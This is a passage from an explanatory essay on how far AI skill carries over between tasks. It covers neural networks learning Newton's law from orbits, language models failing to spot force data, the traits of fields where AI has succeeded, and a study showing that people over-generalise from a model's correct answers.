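next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt²

The first two terms describe how the planet would move if nothing pulled on it, which is in a straight line at the same speed. Besides these, the network needs only the force. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by its shape alone, so calculating the force is the natural way to make a prediction.

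This is good evidence that such networks can represent Newton's law, but it also strengthens the case against inferring understanding from accuracy. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits better than the one that represented the force, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. It would have won a competition for the most accurate forecast, even though what it had learned was less useful. Liu and colleagues also relied on knowledge that a scientist studying an unknown law would lack. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they knew to look for force inside the network.

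The two teams also tested for different things. Liu and colleagues showed that researchers can read the force from the network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues had asked whether the network would use such knowledge on a new task, which it might not do even if it contained the information. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would handle unfamiliar situations better.

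Both experiments used networks trained only on orbits, so their results apply most directly to domain-specific systems. The same weakness may help explain why AlphaFold 3 kept placing molecules in blocked binding sites and why a weather model trained on data without strong storms couldn't forecast one. All of these systems were accurate on familiar cases but had not learned the physics well enough to apply it in new ones.

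General-purpose models are in a different position because they have read about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues tested three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave a model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were wrong. The models surely knew the law, so the problem was recognising when to use it, which is also a form of transfer and one that people often find difficult. But the test was small, and newer models may do better.

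### What the successful fields have in common

If skill carries over only partly, AI's run of successes needs another explanation, which may lie in the fields themselves. In 2020, AlQuraishi thought DeepMind looked for problems with plentiful data and a clear way to score results. The table shows whether several fields have these two features.

| Field | Data to learn from | How quickly people can check an answer | Outcome so far |
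|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Unlimited games of self-play | At once, by the rules | Far better than any person |
| Protein structure | Around 100,000 known structures and billions of sequences | At once, if the structure is known | Close to laboratory accuracy for most single proteins |
| Weather | Four decades of consistent global records | Within days | Better than physical models on most measures |
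| Formal mathematics | Unlimited attempts at proofs | Quickly, by computer | Solutions to famous open problems |
| Drug-like molecules binding to proteins | Few examples for unfamiliar molecules | Slowly, by experiment | Good on familiar cases, much worse on new ones |
| New materials | Many predicted crystals, far fewer confirmed ones | Slowly, and experts may disagree | Several claims that shrank after checking |

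The pattern fits well, although it would be easy to choose only fields that fit. AlQuraishi's list is more persuasive than one written today would be, because he published it before the successes in weather and mathematics and before researchers had documented the problems with drug-like molecules.

Good data and a clear score don't always let machine learning beat existing methods. Researchers who use it to solve the equations of fluid motion can generate as much data as they like and measure every error exactly. Yet McGreivy and Hakim found that good standard methods often beat the networks. One reason may be that standard software already solves these equations very accurately, so a network trained on its output can improve only on speed. Machine-learning weather models had more room to improve on existing physical models, because those contain approximations that records of real weather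 can help correct.

Language models became good at ordinary writing even though nobody has a quick and reliable way to score a letter or summary. They were trained to predict the next word, a task with a clear score and almost unlimited data, and the skill carried over to writing. This is the best-known case of wide transfer in AI, and it is a reason not to assume that fields without a clear score are out of reach. But it required a training task that happened to involve a great deal of what people know, and there may be no equivalent for running a laboratory or raising a child.

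A success in a field that has neither plentiful data nor a quick way to check answers would be more surprising than most of those in the table, and so more informative. Someone looking for early evidence about general AI should watch progress on badly defined work more closely than the next famous problem with a checkable answer.

### How people expect skill to carry over

Most people judge a machine's abilities from a few examples, perhaps as they judge other people's. A person who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but probably has no special knowledge of Japanese literature. A machine that can solve the same physics problems may be unable to do school arithmetic.

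Three of the four researchers who ran the orbit experiment had earlier measured such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024). They showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then revealed how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, business and logic puzzles.

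For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, and a correct answer in one subject rarely affected what they expected in another. To get enough data on the exceptions, the team trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds and showed those more often. The full collection therefore can't be used to measure how often people generalise in everyday life. It does show that they generalise in consistent ways, because a fairly simple language program could predict from the text of two questions whether an answer to one would change expectations about the other.

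The team then used these predictions to estimate how well each model would do if people used it only for questions they expected it to get right. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes were serious, larger models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident about the rest.

This can happen even if the larger model is at least as good on every question. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, so it is right every time. The user then sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided evenly among the subjects,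 it gets a third of them wrong. The second model is less reliable in use because its abilities don't follow the order in which people learn them.

Wang's argument about the Riemann Hypothesis has the same form as this user's mistake. His inference may well hold within mathematics and programming, but it is less safe for tasks such as reading a diagram, which most people find easy and GPT-5 often got wrong.

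The study didn't test whether experts make the same mistake. Its respondents were members of the public, paid through the research website Prolific, who judged an unnamed model from a single answer. AI researchers know much more about how models work and where they tend to fail, which could improve their inferences, but they may also see more of a model's successes than its failures. It would be simple to run the same experiment with AI researchers, mathematicians and professional forecasters. They could estimate a new model's chances on a range of tasks, learn that it had proved an important theorem, and then estimate again. Comparing their second estimates with the model's actual results would show whether experts read too much or too little into a success in one field.
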